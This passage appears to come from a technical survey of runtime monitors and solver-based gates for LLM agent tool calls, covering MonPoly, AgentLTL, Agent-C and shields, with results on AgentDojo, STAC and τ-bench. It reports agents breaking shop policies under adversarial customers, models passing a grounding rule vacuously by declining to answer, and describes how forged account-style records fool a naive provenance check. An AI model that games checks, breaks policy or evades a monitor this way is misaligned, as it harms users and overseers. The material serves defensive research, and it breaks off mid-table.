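In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired at that call, which is still early enough to prevent harm if the monitor checks calls before the tool runs them. For STAC, the shares were 11.8% and 61.5%. The 52.4% probably overstates how much warning the rules give about the attack itself. They fire on any unapproved risky action, so an early alarm may concern a legitimate step of the user's own task.

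### Missing approvals and misread tool names

None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval. With *approved* false at every step, the formula above reduces to

$$\mathsf{G}\ \forall a\ \neg\mathit{risky}(a)$$

which forbids all risky actions whatever came before. A list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge. The 70.1% therefore measures how many attacks involve a risky type of action, and gives no evidence for or against temporal logic.

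Better parsing can't recover the approvals. An AgentDojo run has a single user message, which states the task, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything later. STAC has several user turns, but permission came before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 chains. The recordings also have no timestamps, so rules such as "consent within the last 24 hours" can't be checked on them. MonPoly checked timed rules on logs the researchers wrote themselves, allowing an export 12 hours after consent and flagging one 48 hours after it. This confirms that the formula expresses the intended rule, but not that it catches attacks.

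A comparison used 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, whose policy requires the agent to ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of these runs, the user explicitly gave permission before such a change. Finding these approvals required searching the users' messages, because none of the 26 tools records them. So approvals do occur when a user is present to give them, but τ-bench has no attacks for a monitor to detect.

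Keyword mapping also caused errors. An early version of the adapter treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an acknowledgement, and therefore as an approval. Those letters also occur in "slack", so 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` counted as approvals and prevented every later rule in their runs from firing. Fixing this and making a related correction raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. MonPoly, its verified version, DejaVu and the researchers' own program all flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so the choice of monitor made no difference.

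### Where a payee came from

The history matters more when a rule refers to data. Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs with identical calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In the first, the user has an invoice from a supplier, and the money goes to an account that appears among the past transactions. In the second, an email contains a hostile instruction, and the money goes to an account that appears only in the text of that email. A rule that checks the payee's history can tell these runs apart:

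$$\mathsf{G}\ \forall p\ \big(\mathit{transfer}(p) \to \mathsf{O}\,\mathit{known\_payee}(p)\big)$$

A payee is "known" if its account appeared earlier as the sender or recipient in a structured record. A similar rule for office work lets the agent email only addresses that an earlier tool result listed as belonging to a contact or participant.

| Rule | Attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
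| Banking: any unapproved money action | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Office work: any unapproved export | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Office work: email to an unknown contact | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The benign samples are small, so the researchers also pooled the runs of all the models in AgentDojo's archive. The payee rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 benign banking runs and added none. The p-value is tiny but not very informative, since adding a condition to a rule can only make it fire less often. It is more useful to compare the false alarms removed with the detections lost. In the GPT-4o banking runs, the rule eliminated almost half of the false alarms and lost about an eighth of the detections. A gate using it would still stop a quarter of ordinary banking tasks, which would annoy most customers.

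This rule relies on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, and an attacker may be able to influence that record. A naive check accepts any value that appears in text formatted like an account record, but some of the text in a trace comes from outsiders, who can imitate that format. In the researchers' tests, adding imitation records made the naive check accept 94% of the banking payees and 99% of the email recipients it had previously flagged. The attack targets the monitor, so it doesn't need to manipulate the language model any further.

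The repair ties each value to a lookup, so a payee counts as known only if it appears in the response to a query the agent issued. With this change, none of the imitation records got through, and the rates in the table stayed the same. The naive and repaired checks behave identically on ordinary runs, so a benchmark without an adversary can't show which one a developer has built.

The repair fails if the attacker controls the tool that answers the query or can forge the query itself. In the tests, the imitation records did not answer any query, but a hostile email that the agent asked to read does arrive as a genuine response. The monitor must therefore also distinguish tools that return trustworthy records from tools that return text anyone could have written. Kekatos and colleagues include this distinction in their proposed specification, along with three conditions they could not test: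 a trusted contact must predate the session, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee needs the user's explicit confirmation.

Other systems track provenance while the agent runs instead of reconstructing it from a log. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two, CaMeL and Fides. CaMeL separates the agent's control flow from the data it reads and restricts how outside data can influence the agent's actions. Fides attaches confidentiality and integrity labels to data and enforces them during execution.

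Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval ID, session ID, the state before, the state after, and a trust domain. The program that runs the tools already has this information when it makes a call, so recording it takes little extra work. But the approval field will stay empty unless the benchmark also gives a user the chance to approve actions.

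### Putting the monitor in front of the tools

MonPoly can also check calls before they run. *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds it into two multi-agent frameworks. Agents may exchange only structured messages with typed fields, so the adapter does not have to interpret free text. One rule requires a query of the patient database within the hour before agents message patients. Another masks phone numbers in reports to a supervisor. No attack succeeded in the tests, and the checks added 4.87% to the running time on average. The evaluation covered only three applications, with 20 synthetic queries for each according to Kekatos and colleagues.

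Ferrando proves that such a gate keeps every completed action within a safety rule under four assumptions:

1. Every action with an effect passes through the gate.
2. The system checks and executes actions one at a time.
3. The gate rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does stop the action.

Without the second assumption, an agent could break a rule by making two requests at once. Suppose a shop allows one refund per order. If the agent requests two refunds for the same order and the gate checks both requests before either has gone through, it will find no earlier refund and allow both.

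A gate also has to distinguish attempts from completed actions. Suppose the agent tries to change Noah's order and the gate refuses. A monitor for "the agent never requests an unauthorised change" will then report a permanent violation, and a gate that blocks whenever its monitor reports a violation will refuse every later call, including harmless ones. Resetting the monitor would also erase the record that Mia has authenticated. Ferrando's solution checks whether the current request is acceptable given the completed actions, and keeps the failed attempt in a separate audit log.

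### AgentLTL: scoring, gating and training

AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez, uses one set of rules to score finished traces, gate calls, and train a model. Its language combines LTL operators and quantifiers with ready-made predicates, such as "the agent called this tool with these arguments", "the first call of one tool came before the first call of another" and "the agent called this tool exactly three times". Developers can add their own predicates as ordinary functions.

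The ready-made predicates check the whole trace, regardless of the position the temporal operator has reached. With them, the rule "every search is eventually followed by a citation" would pass even if the only citation came before the search, so it needs a custom predicate that looks at the current position. "Before" is false if either call never happens, so using it for the shop's authentication rule would repeat the mistake of plain "until".

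Each constraint $\kappa_i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the compliance score of a trace is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{\text{violated}} w_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} w_i}$$

The weights range from 1 for exact arguments to 4 for the overall order of calls. The score is more lenient than conformance. In one of Elkoussy and Perez's examples, the weights total 46.5, so a trace that breaks one constraint of weight 4 still scores 0.91. That score would be misleadingly high if the broken constraint were "authenticate first".

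The benchmark has twelve kinds of task, such as loops and branches, which agents solve with simple arithmetic tools. The tools have meaningless names like `tool_a`, so a model can't guess the procedure from them. Without enforcement, seven open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, had average compliance scores between 0.60 and 0.91. These scores often didn't match the models' accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but satisfied only 15% of the constraints on overall order. Some of those violations may be harmless, because the constraints come from a single reference trace and a model can break them by batching several calls into one step. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score, 0.87, but was right in only 43% of runs.

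A separate experiment used the rule that every file, function or identifier in an answer must have appeared in a file that the agent read. Three models answered questions about where 16 Python projects define certain functions and classes. Under the default prompt, about half of the answers from each of the two larger models were correct, but all of these failed the rule. More answers passed under a stricter prompt, mostly because the models declined to answer, and a refusal passes vacuously because it names nothing. A language-model judge agreed with the rule on 77.6% of the traces. This is weak support for the rule, because both rejected most answers and chance alone would therefore produce about 75% agreement.

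When used as a gate, AgentLTL adds each proposed call to the trace so far and refuses the call if it would permanently violate a constraint. The milder of two settings gives the agent a warning and allows the call if the agent immediately repeats it exactly, so it cannot guarantee that the constraints hold. This setting raised the compliance scores of five of the seven models, but five of the seven also gave fewer correct answers.

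Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 simplified tasks. The compliance score made up half of the reward, while answer correctness and similarity to the reference trace made up a quarter each.

| Test tasks | Correct before | Correct after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Patterns absent from training | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
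| Familiar patterns, new tool names | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The improvement on new patterns and new tool names suggests that the model learned something about following procedures rather than only memorising sequences. On the full benchmark, it also cut its tool calls from about 50 per task to 9, as it stopped cycling through the tools without making progress. These results don't isolate the effect of the temporal rules, since half of the reward came from the other two terms. Training also made the model worse at tasks with a fixed pair of nested loops, where it went from six correct answers out of seven to one.

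## Checking each tool call with an SMT solver

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built to block forbidden tool calls, keeps the whole trace, whereas MonPoly keeps a summary of the past and updates it at every event. Before each call, the SMT solver Z3 checks whether the trace, the call and the rules are consistent with one another. This also works for rules about the future, such as "close every file you open", because the solver can search for a way to finish the run without breaking a rule.

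### Five predicates

In Agent-C's trace, the event at position $t$, counted from 0, has tool $T_t$, input $x_t$, output $y_t$ and state $\sigma_t$ before the call. Developers write rules with five predicates, each of which translates into first-order logic. Below, $P$ and $Q$ are tools, and $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are conditions on the calls.

| Predicate | Meaning | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ) | every call of P satisfies φ | $\forall t.\ T_t = P \to \varphi$ |
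| Exists(P, φ) | some call of P satisfies φ | $\exists t.\ T_t = P \land \varphi$ |
| Before(P, φ, Q, ψ) | each call of P that satisfies φ has an earlier call of Q that satisfies ψ | $\forall t.\ (T_t = P \land \varphi) \to \exists t' < t.\ (T_{t'} = Q \land \psi)$ |
| After(P, φ, Q, ψ) | each call of P that satisfies φ has a later call of Q that satisfies ψ | $\forall t.\ (T_t = P \land \varphi) \to \exists t' > t.\ (T_{t'} = Q \land \psi)$ |
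| Seq(P, φ, Q, ψ) | a call of P satisfying φ happens, and a call of Q satisfying ψ happens later | $\exists t, t'.\ t < t' \land T_t = P \land \varphi \land T_{t'} = Q \land \psi$ |

The condition $\psi$ can compare the two calls, for example by requiring that they name the same file. Developers can combine the predicates with "and", "or" and "not".

*Before* and *Seq* are easy to confuse. *Before* holds in a run where $P$ never happens, but *Seq* requires both calls to happen. A shop that wrote its authentication rule with *Seq* would therefore repeat the mistake of plain "until".

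Constraints on the order of three calls need more care. To require an authentication, then a confirmation, then a refund, one could follow Kamath and colleagues' suggestion and join three *Seq* predicates, one for each pair of tools. But different calls to the same tool can satisfy different predicates. The trace "confirm, authenticate, refund, confirm" satisfies all three, although no confirmation falls between the authentication and the refund. Chaining *Before* predicates is too strict. "Refund only after a confirmation" together with "confirm only after an authentication" also forbids unauthenticated confirmations that have nothing to do with a refund.

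The language has no operator for the immediately next step. Its positions aren't clock times, so a time limit such as the airline's 24 hours for cancellations has to be represented in the state.

### Looking up the state

Many rules depend on facts that the trace may not contain, as the refund rule depends on how Mia paid. Agent-C gets these facts from read-only lookup functions that the tools' developers supply. It works out in advance from the rules which lookups each tool needs, and runs them whenever the model proposes a call to that tool. The retail domain of τ-bench has eleven lookups, including ones for who owns an order, what its status is, and whether a given payment method is the original one.

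Kamath and colleagues encode the refund rule as a condition on the return tool:

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
|| contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

They call this a faithful translation, but the policy allows only a gift card that the customer already has. The second line only tests whether the payment ID contains "gift_card", so somebody else's card would pass too. τ-bench's own tools reject payment methods outside the customer's profile, which probably blocked such payments in the experiments. A shop whose tools lacked that check would need another lookup to confirm that the card belongs to the customer.

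### The test, worked by hand

For the shop, the rule about reading orders looks like this, with simplified tool names:

```
before(
  read_order(order = o), True,
  f: authenticate(email = .*),
  output(f) != "not found" && output(f) == state(owner(o))
)
```

Its translation is

$$\forall t.\ T_t = \mathit{read} \to \exists t' < t.\ \big(T_{t'} = \mathit{auth} \land y_{t'} \neq \text{“not found”} \land y_{t'} = \mathit{owner}_t\big)$$

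where $\mathit{owner}_t$ is the result of the lookup just before the call at position $t$.

Let $\llbracket\tau\rrbracket$ be the formula that describes the trace, including the proposed call, and $\llbracket\Psi\rrbracket$ the translated specification. Agent-C allows the call if

$$\llbracket\tau\rrbracket \land \llbracket\Psi\rrbracket$$

is satisfiable. The first part fixes the events up to the proposed call and leaves all later positions open, so a solution is a complete run that starts with this trace and obeys every rule. It would be far too strict to require that every continuation obey the rules, since an agent can nearly always do something forbidden later.

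In the earlier bad trace, the agent's first call reads order W1, so the trace formula fixes $T_0 = \mathit{read}$ and $\mathit{owner}_0 = \text{mia}$. With $t = 0$, the rule requires an authentication before position 0, but there is no earlier position. Later calls cannot change this, so the formula is unsatisfiable and Agent-C rejects the call.

If the agent authenticates first, position 0 holds an authentication with output "mia", and position 1 holds the proposed read, again with owner "mia". For $t = 1$ the solver can choose $t' = 0$, because that call uses the right tool and its output is not an error and equals the owner. If the agent makes no further calls, there is nothing else to check, so the formula is satisfiable and the call runs.

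If the agent then proposes to read Noah's order W2, the lookup returns "noah". The only authentication in the trace returned "mia", so no $t'$ satisfies the constraint and the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

### Rules about what must still happen

To handle rules such as "close every file you open", the logic must represent the end of a run. Agent-C adds a special event, *End*, and requires that it happens at some point and that every later position also holds *End*.

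$$\exists t.\ \tau[t] = \mathit{End} \qquad\qquad \forall t, t'.\ (t' > t \land \tau[t] = \mathit{End}) \to \tau[t'] = \mathit{End}$$

With the rule After(open(file = f₁), True, close(file = f₂), f₁ == f₂), the solver gives these results:

| Trace in the formula | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| open(a) | satisfiable | the run can continue with close(a) and then end |
| open(a), *End* | unsatisfiable | all later positions hold *End*, so no close can follow |
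| open(a), open(b), close(a), *End* | unsatisfiable | file b stays open |
| open(a), close(a), *End* | satisfiable | the close has already happened |

The agent may therefore open the file, but it may not end the run there. In monitoring terms, Agent-C blocks a call that would make the specification permanently false, but allows the specification to be "false for now" until the agent tries to end the run.

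When the model writes text without a tool call, Agent-C treats this as an attempt to end the run, adds *End* to the trace and runs the solver. If the result is "satisfiable", the user gets the text and the run ends safely. Otherwise the run ends with an error marker, and in the published algorithm the model gets no second chance to close the file. Agent-C therefore detects and marks a breach of an *After* rule but doesn't prevent it. A "satisfiable" result also means only that a compliant continuation exists in theory, and the file system could still fail to close the file.

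The same optimism is why no rule may refer to the output of a future call or to the state at a future step. If a rule could require that a later payment succeed, the solver could satisfy it by choosing "success" as the output. *After* conditions can therefore refer only to the inputs of the two calls. The restriction also applies to *Seq* and to a negated *Before*, since both require an event that may not have happened yet.

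### Generating a call that passes

A plain refusal leaves the model with nothing to run, so Agent-C also tries to obtain a different call. How it does this depends on its access to the model. With open-weight models it can intervene while the model writes the call:

1. The model generates a tool name, within a grammar that permits only well-formed calls.
2. It generates the arguments one at a time. If a value has the wrong type, Agent-C discards that argument and the model tries again.
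3. Once the call has all the arguments it needs, Agent-C runs the lookups and the solver.
4. If the result is "satisfiable", the call goes to the tool runner. Otherwise Agent-C deletes the tokens back to the start of the tool name, and the model generates another call.

The last step saves work because the model doesn't have to process the prompt again. Kamath and colleagues ran the open models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token, so an unmodified retry would produce the same call. Agent-C therefore penalises the choices that led to the violation. In the published algorithm, the solver checks only complete calls, although the paper's introduction mentions checks on parts of a call. Earlier checks cover only the grammar and the types.

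Companies that host closed models don't reveal the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so this kind of backtracking is impossible. Agent-C instead requests a whole response, checks the tool call in it, and sends the entire prompt again if the call fails the check. The published algorithm adds nothing to the prompt between attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also ran at temperature 0, so an immediate retry would usually return the same call.

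After a fixed number of failed attempts (Kamath and colleagues do not give the number), Agent-C itself calls a tool named `emit_error`. This tool changes no data and returns a message with possible reasons for the failure, which the model reads in the next round. In one τ-bench task, a customer named Aarav Anderson wanted to exchange two tea kettles. Qwen3-8B first tried to read the order, and Agent-C rejected the call. In the next round, the model looked him up by name and postcode, then went on to complete the exchange.

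Such feedback matters because an agent that learns only that a call failed may repeat it. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour with other guards.

### The soundness theorem

Agent-C's central single-step guarantee is that if a trace satisfies the specification and Agent-C returns a tool call, the trace with that call appended also satisfies it. As above, a trace satisfies the specification if a compliant continuation exists.

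The proof covers the two places where the algorithm can return a call. The first returns the model's call, and the algorithm reaches it only after the solver has returned "satisfiable". The second returns `emit_error`, which no rule mentions, so adding it to the trace doesn't affect whether the trace satisfies the rules.

Kamath and colleagues extend this to whole runs with a second theorem, that every run ending with the safe *End* marker was compliant at every step. They prove it by induction over the steps of the agent loop. Their argument is weaker than it looks for the step that adds a completed call's output to the trace. They argue that this step preserves compliance because no rule may refer to the output of a current or future call. However, a rule about a later call may refer to that output once the call that produced it is in the past.

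Suppose the rules require a refund at some point, permit refunds only after a successful authentication, and allow only one authentication attempt. The solver accepts the attempt because it could succeed. If it fails, no continuation can comply with the rules, and Agent-C rejects every later call except its own error messages. The theorem still holds, for the simpler reason that the solver checks the complete trace before a safe ending. If that trace satisfies the rules, a compliant continuation existed at every earlier step. Rules built only from *Before* can't trap an agent in this way, because stopping immediately always complies with them.

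The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The lookups return correct values.
- No other process changes the tools' data while the agent is running.
- The solver is right whenever it returns "satisfiable".
- The specification doesn't contradict itself. If it does, every formula is unsatisfiable and the agent can do nothing.

A real shop would often break the condition that no other process changes the order between the lookup and the call. Suppose Mia asks to cancel an order, and the lookup returns the status "pending". If the warehouse ships the parcel before the cancellation runs, the check has approved a call that the policy forbids. τ-bench avoids this because no other process uses the agent's database. A shop could put the lookup and the call into one database transaction, which would prevent other programs from changing the order until the call finishes.

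The theorem also doesn't promise progress. An agent that only ever emits errors satisfies it.

### Timeouts and undecidable formulas

Agent-C's formulas contain quantifiers over positions in the trace, and its language includes multiplication, string length and string concatenation. No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind, and whole-number multiplication is enough to cause this problem. Z3 may therefore return "unknown" or never finish, and Kamath and colleagues set a two-minute limit.

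Agent-C discards a call unless the solver returns "satisfiable", so a timeout can't let a violation through. This rule may also block a permitted call, and the agent then wastes a retry. Kamath and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Anand and colleagues reduce the risk by giving Z3 only quantifier-free conditions on arguments and handling the order of calls separately.

Many practical rules can be checked without a search. If all the rules have the *Before* form, the best continuation is always to stop, so the checker only has to evaluate each rule on the past events, whose values are all recorded. An ordinary program can do that with a loop over the earlier calls. The rules that Kamath and colleagues print for authentication, profiles and cancellations all have this form. The solver becomes useful when a specification contains *After*, *Exists* or *Seq*, or when several rules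 together leave no way to finish.

Checks of this simpler kind are fast. The verifier in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) took a median of 0.6 milliseconds per call to evaluate 43 rules on τ²-bench, and 99% of its checks took less than 1.4 milliseconds.

### Results on the ordinary τ-bench tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested five models from 2025 on all the retail and airline tasks, three times each, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer. They wrote the policies by hand in the languages of Agent-C and AgentSpec, the rule-based guardrail. DynaGuard, the language-model judge, received the policy as text. All three guards rejected forbidden calls and returned an error message. The researchers also gave the agent a tool to record that the customer had confirmed an action, so the trace contains the agent's account of the confirmation.

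Each cell below gives conformance and then utility, in percent.

| Domain and agent | No guard | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-8B | 23.5 / 11.3 | 69.2 / 7.2 | 85.8 / 29.4 | 100 / 42.1 |
| Retail, Qwen3-14B | 31.4 / 17.5 | 79.8 / 8.4 | 85.2 / 32.0 | 100 / 52.8 |
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7 / 25.5 | 77.1 / 9.6 | 84.1 / 37.4 | 100 / 53.3 |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 / 76.5 | not tested | not tested | 100 / 80.5 |
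| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9 / 71.0 | not tested | not tested | 100 / 73.6 |
| Airline, Qwen3-8B | 34.7 / 12.0 | 65.8 / 16.8 | 65.3 / 26.7 | 100 / 39.3 |
| Airline, Qwen3-14B | 30.7 / 14.7 | 74.7 / 24.0 | 73.3 / 34.0 | 100 / 35.2 |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3 / 17.3 | 69.4 / 17.0 | 79.3 / 38.7 | 100 / 35.8 |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 / 42.0 | not tested | not tested | 100 / 43.5 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3 / 38.0 | not tested | not tested | 100 / 42.8 |

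The theorem predicts the 100% conformance column, so this result mainly confirms that the implementation works. The utility figures are more informative, since a guard could also reach full conformance by blocking every call. Utility rises two- to fourfold for the small open models, partly because a run must conform to score at all. An unguarded agent that reads the order before authenticating scores zero even if it then completes the exchange correctly, but it would score one if a rejected call made it authenticate first.

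The gains for the two closed models range from 1.5 to 4.8 points. The smallest, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks, is about as large as the variation between trials.

AgentSpec did better than Agent-C in one case, the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, although its runs conformed less often. DynaGuard raised conformance but lowered retail utility below that of the unguarded agents. On the tea kettle task, DynaGuard rejected many calls yet let the agent read the order without authenticating anyone. Kamath and colleagues left both guards out of the tests on closed models because neither can guarantee conformance. Including them would have been useful, because agents using closed models already conformed in more than 90% of retail runs, and a cheaper guard might have been enough.

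The utility figures in the paper's abstract changed between versions. In the December 2025 abstract, utility rises from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. In the ICLR 2026 abstract, it rises from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The ICLR figures equal the averages over all 165 ordinary tasks in the table.

In both versions, conformance without a guard is 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. These averages include 34 adversarial tasks. On the ordinary tasks alone, both models score about 86%, so GPT-5's lead comes from the adversarial tasks.

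### The adversarial tasks

For each domain, Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Retail customers try to change other people's orders, refuse to identify themselves, cancel parcels that have already arrived, or demand a refund to the wrong account. Airline customers try to remove checked bags or passengers from a booking, get compensation they aren't entitled to, or pay with too many certificates. Many insist when the agent refuses. A typical instruction to the customer is to claim that the other account is also theirs and that they have forgotten its email address.

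A run counts as harmful if the agent breaks the policy and also carries out a sequence of calls that the researchers had listed as malicious for that task. The unguarded agents had these results, in percent:

| Agent without a guard | Retail: conforming | Retail: harmful | Airline: conforming | Airline: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9 | 17.6 | 62.1 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4 | 22.9 | 74.5 | 13.7 |
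| Qwen3-32B | 70.6 | 13.7 | 84.3 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 47.1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 70.6 | 3.9 | 78.4 | 2.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 13 of the 17 retail tasks and completed the harmful goal in five. The first count is higher because a single forbidden lookup is a violation, while harm requires the whole malicious sequence. With 17 tasks, each task accounts for 5.9 percentage points.

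The Qwen models conformed more often on the adversarial tasks than on ordinary ones, probably because the adversarial conversations were shorter and gave them fewer chances to break a rule. Qwen3-32B spent about 18 seconds on an adversarial retail task and 319 on an ordinary one.

Agent-C had 100% conformance and 0% harm with every model. The harm figure adds no information, because a run counts as harmful only if it violates the policy. It would have been more useful to count how often a guarded agent completed the malicious sequence, whether or not the run conformed to the policy. Even one conforming run that did so would have exposed a gap in the formal rules, but the published measure would count it as harmless.

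The other guards' harm rates ranged from zero to 19.6%. DynaGuard had the highest rate, with Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, where the unguarded agent's rate was 13.7%. AgentSpec had no harmful runs in four of the six combinations of open model and domain. These comparisons rest on very few runs, and some runs seem to be missing. AgentSpec's figures for Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, 85.7% conforming and 14.3% harmful, match 12 and 2 tasks out of 14 but are impossible with 17 tasks.

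### Time and tokens

With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 333 seconds on average without a guard and 480 seconds under Agent-C, an increase of 44%. It took 409 seconds under AgentSpec and 494 under DynaGuard. DynaGuard also needed about 12 GB more graphics memory than Agent-C because it runs a second model.

Kamath and colleagues call Agent-C's overhead modest, but it was larger for the smaller models. Agent-C more than doubled the time for ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-14B (from 130 to 272 seconds) and Qwen3-8B (from 149 to 331 seconds). The figures don't show how much of the increase came from the solver. Tokens per request to the model barely changed, so longer conversations, the lookups and slower token generation could also have contributed.

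In a separate comparison, the researchers measured the value of backtracking by running Qwen3-8B on the ordinary tasks, once with backtracking and once by resending the prompt as they would for a closed model. Token counts are averages per request to the agent.

| | Retail: backtracking | Retail: resending | Airline: backtracking | Airline: resending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 42.1% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
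| Input tokens | 4,156 | 5,437 | 3,885 | 6,522 |
| Output tokens | 359 | 600 | 415 | 899 |
| Rejected output tokens | 18 | 257 | 23 | 498 |

Conformance was 100% in both modes, as expected, because both use the same solver check. Resending discards the whole response whenever its tool call fails the check. On airline tasks it discarded more than half of all output tokens, which users of closed models still have to pay for.

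### When a language model supplies the facts

Agent-C's guarantee depends on reading the state directly from the tools. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) also runs Z3 before each call, but uses a language model to extract the facts from the conversation. If the model misreads the booking date, the solver correctly checks the call against the wrong date and can allow a call that violates the policy.

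Missing facts can also lead the solver to allow a call it should block. It may choose any value for a variable that nobody has fixed, and it allows the call if some choice satisfies the rules. Incomplete rules had the same effect. One automatically generated encoding allowed cancellation of bookings less than 24 hours old but did not forbid cancellation of older ones, so a call to cancel an older booking went through. Winston and colleagues found such gaps by running the benchmark and repaired them by hand.

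Winston and colleagues tested the check on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and GPT-4o extracting the facts. After a rejection, the agent received the smallest set of conflicting conditions as an explanation and could try again up to three times. About half of the unguarded agent's calls that changed the database were invalid, and the check lowered this to 29%. The guarded agent also made fewer correct changes. Overall task success stayed about the same but became more consistent. When the agent had to succeed on four attempts in a row instead of one, its success rate fell by 26% with the check and by 40% without it. The 29% probably also includes permitted calls with mistakes such as a wrong flight number, because the study compares calls with those the benchmark expects.

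### VerAct and language models as verifiers

In Nguyen's *VerAct*, as in Agent-C, a language model proposes actions and a symbolic component decides whether they are safe. The constraints include medication limits, financial thresholds and prerequisites for an operation. Over 28,080 episodes with four language models, VerAct completed 80.1% of tasks with no constraint violations, compared with 15.4% for guardrails based on generated code. As with Agent-C, a checker that blocks every violation should have a violation rate of zero, so the success rate is the more interesting result. It can't be compared with Agent-C's utility because the tasks are different.

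In VerAct's experiments, having language models verify their own actions lowered performance by 41%. Nguyen attributes 62.9% of the errors to confusion about time and 33.5% to arithmetic. A solver handles both kinds of reasoning exactly.

Controlled tests in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) support this for temporal constraints. The models had to judge whether a synthetic trace satisfied a rule such as "A happens at some point, and B happens later". Their accuracy fell as the distance between the two events grew and as the number of constraints and propositions increased. A longer gap between an authentication and a refund can slow a check by Z3 or a monitor, but it doesn't make the check less accurate.

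## Shields computed from a specification

Agent-C permits a call if there is some compliant way to finish the run. This test is too permissive when compliance depends on someone else. Suppose a shop's agent can reserve an item, a rule requires it to release the item soon afterwards, and each release needs approval from a warehouse manager who may never answer. The solver can find a compliant run in which the manager approves, so Agent-C permits the reservation. If the manager does not approve, the agent can no longer obey the rule.

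In the original technical sense, a shield permits a call only if the agent can still follow the rules afterwards, whatever its environment does. Some later systems, such as *ShieldAgent*, use the word more loosely. *ShieldAgent* is a guardrail agent that checks actions against rules taken from policy documents.

### Circuits and learning agents

The idea comes from hardware design. A circuit can be too complex to verify in full, so *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer et al., 2015) proposes attaching a small second circuit that corrects the first one's output whenever that output would break one of a few critical rules. The paper's example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green at once, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may pass from one road to the other only through a phase in which both are red. The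 third rule depends on the past, so the shield has to store which road had green. It also has to act at once, because a traffic light can't pause while the shield waits for more information.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shielding to programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Such a program tries actions before it knows their effects, so the shield must enforce the rules from the first step. The shield doesn't depend on how the program learns or decides, so the method also applies to language models.

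### Solving a safety game

The calculation treats the agent and its environment as opponents in a game. The game has a finite set of states, some of which are safe. In each round the agent chooses an action $a$ in the current state $s$, and the environment then chooses the next state from a set $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ of possible outcomes. The agent wins if the game never leaves the safe states. (In Alshiekh and colleagues' version the environment moves first in each round, but a tool's result comes after the call, so the order here is reversed.)

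Let $F$ be the set of safe states. The solution starts from $F$ and repeatedly removes states in which the agent has no reliable action left:

$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action } a \text{ has } \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W_i \,\}$$

The sets can only shrink, so they stop changing after finitely many rounds. The resulting fixed point $W$ is called the winning region. It is the largest set of safe states in which the agent can remain whatever the environment does, since no round removes a state from such a set. In state $s$, the shield permits exactly the actions $a$ with $\mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W$.

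Suppose the agent must release the item within two calls of reserving it. The deadline turns the obligation into a safety property. The game then has five states, and only Overdue is unsafe.

| State | Situation | Calls and their possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Free | nothing reserved | search → Free; reserve → Held |
| Held | item reserved, two calls left | ask → Approved or Unapproved; search → Unapproved |
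| Approved | release approved, one call left | release → Free; search → Overdue |
| Unapproved | no approval, one call left | any call → Overdue |
| Overdue | deadline missed | any call → Overdue |

The first round removes Unapproved, because every call from there leads to Overdue. The second removes Held, because searching leads to Unapproved and asking may lead there too. Free stays because the agent can keep searching, and Approved stays because the agent can release the item. A third round removes nothing, so $W$ contains Free and Approved. The shield therefore blocks the reservation, whose only outcome is Held.

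The satisfiability test uses the same calculation but requires only that at least one outcome of some action stay in the set, rather than every outcome.

| Round | Every outcome must stay in the set | Some outcome must stay in the set |
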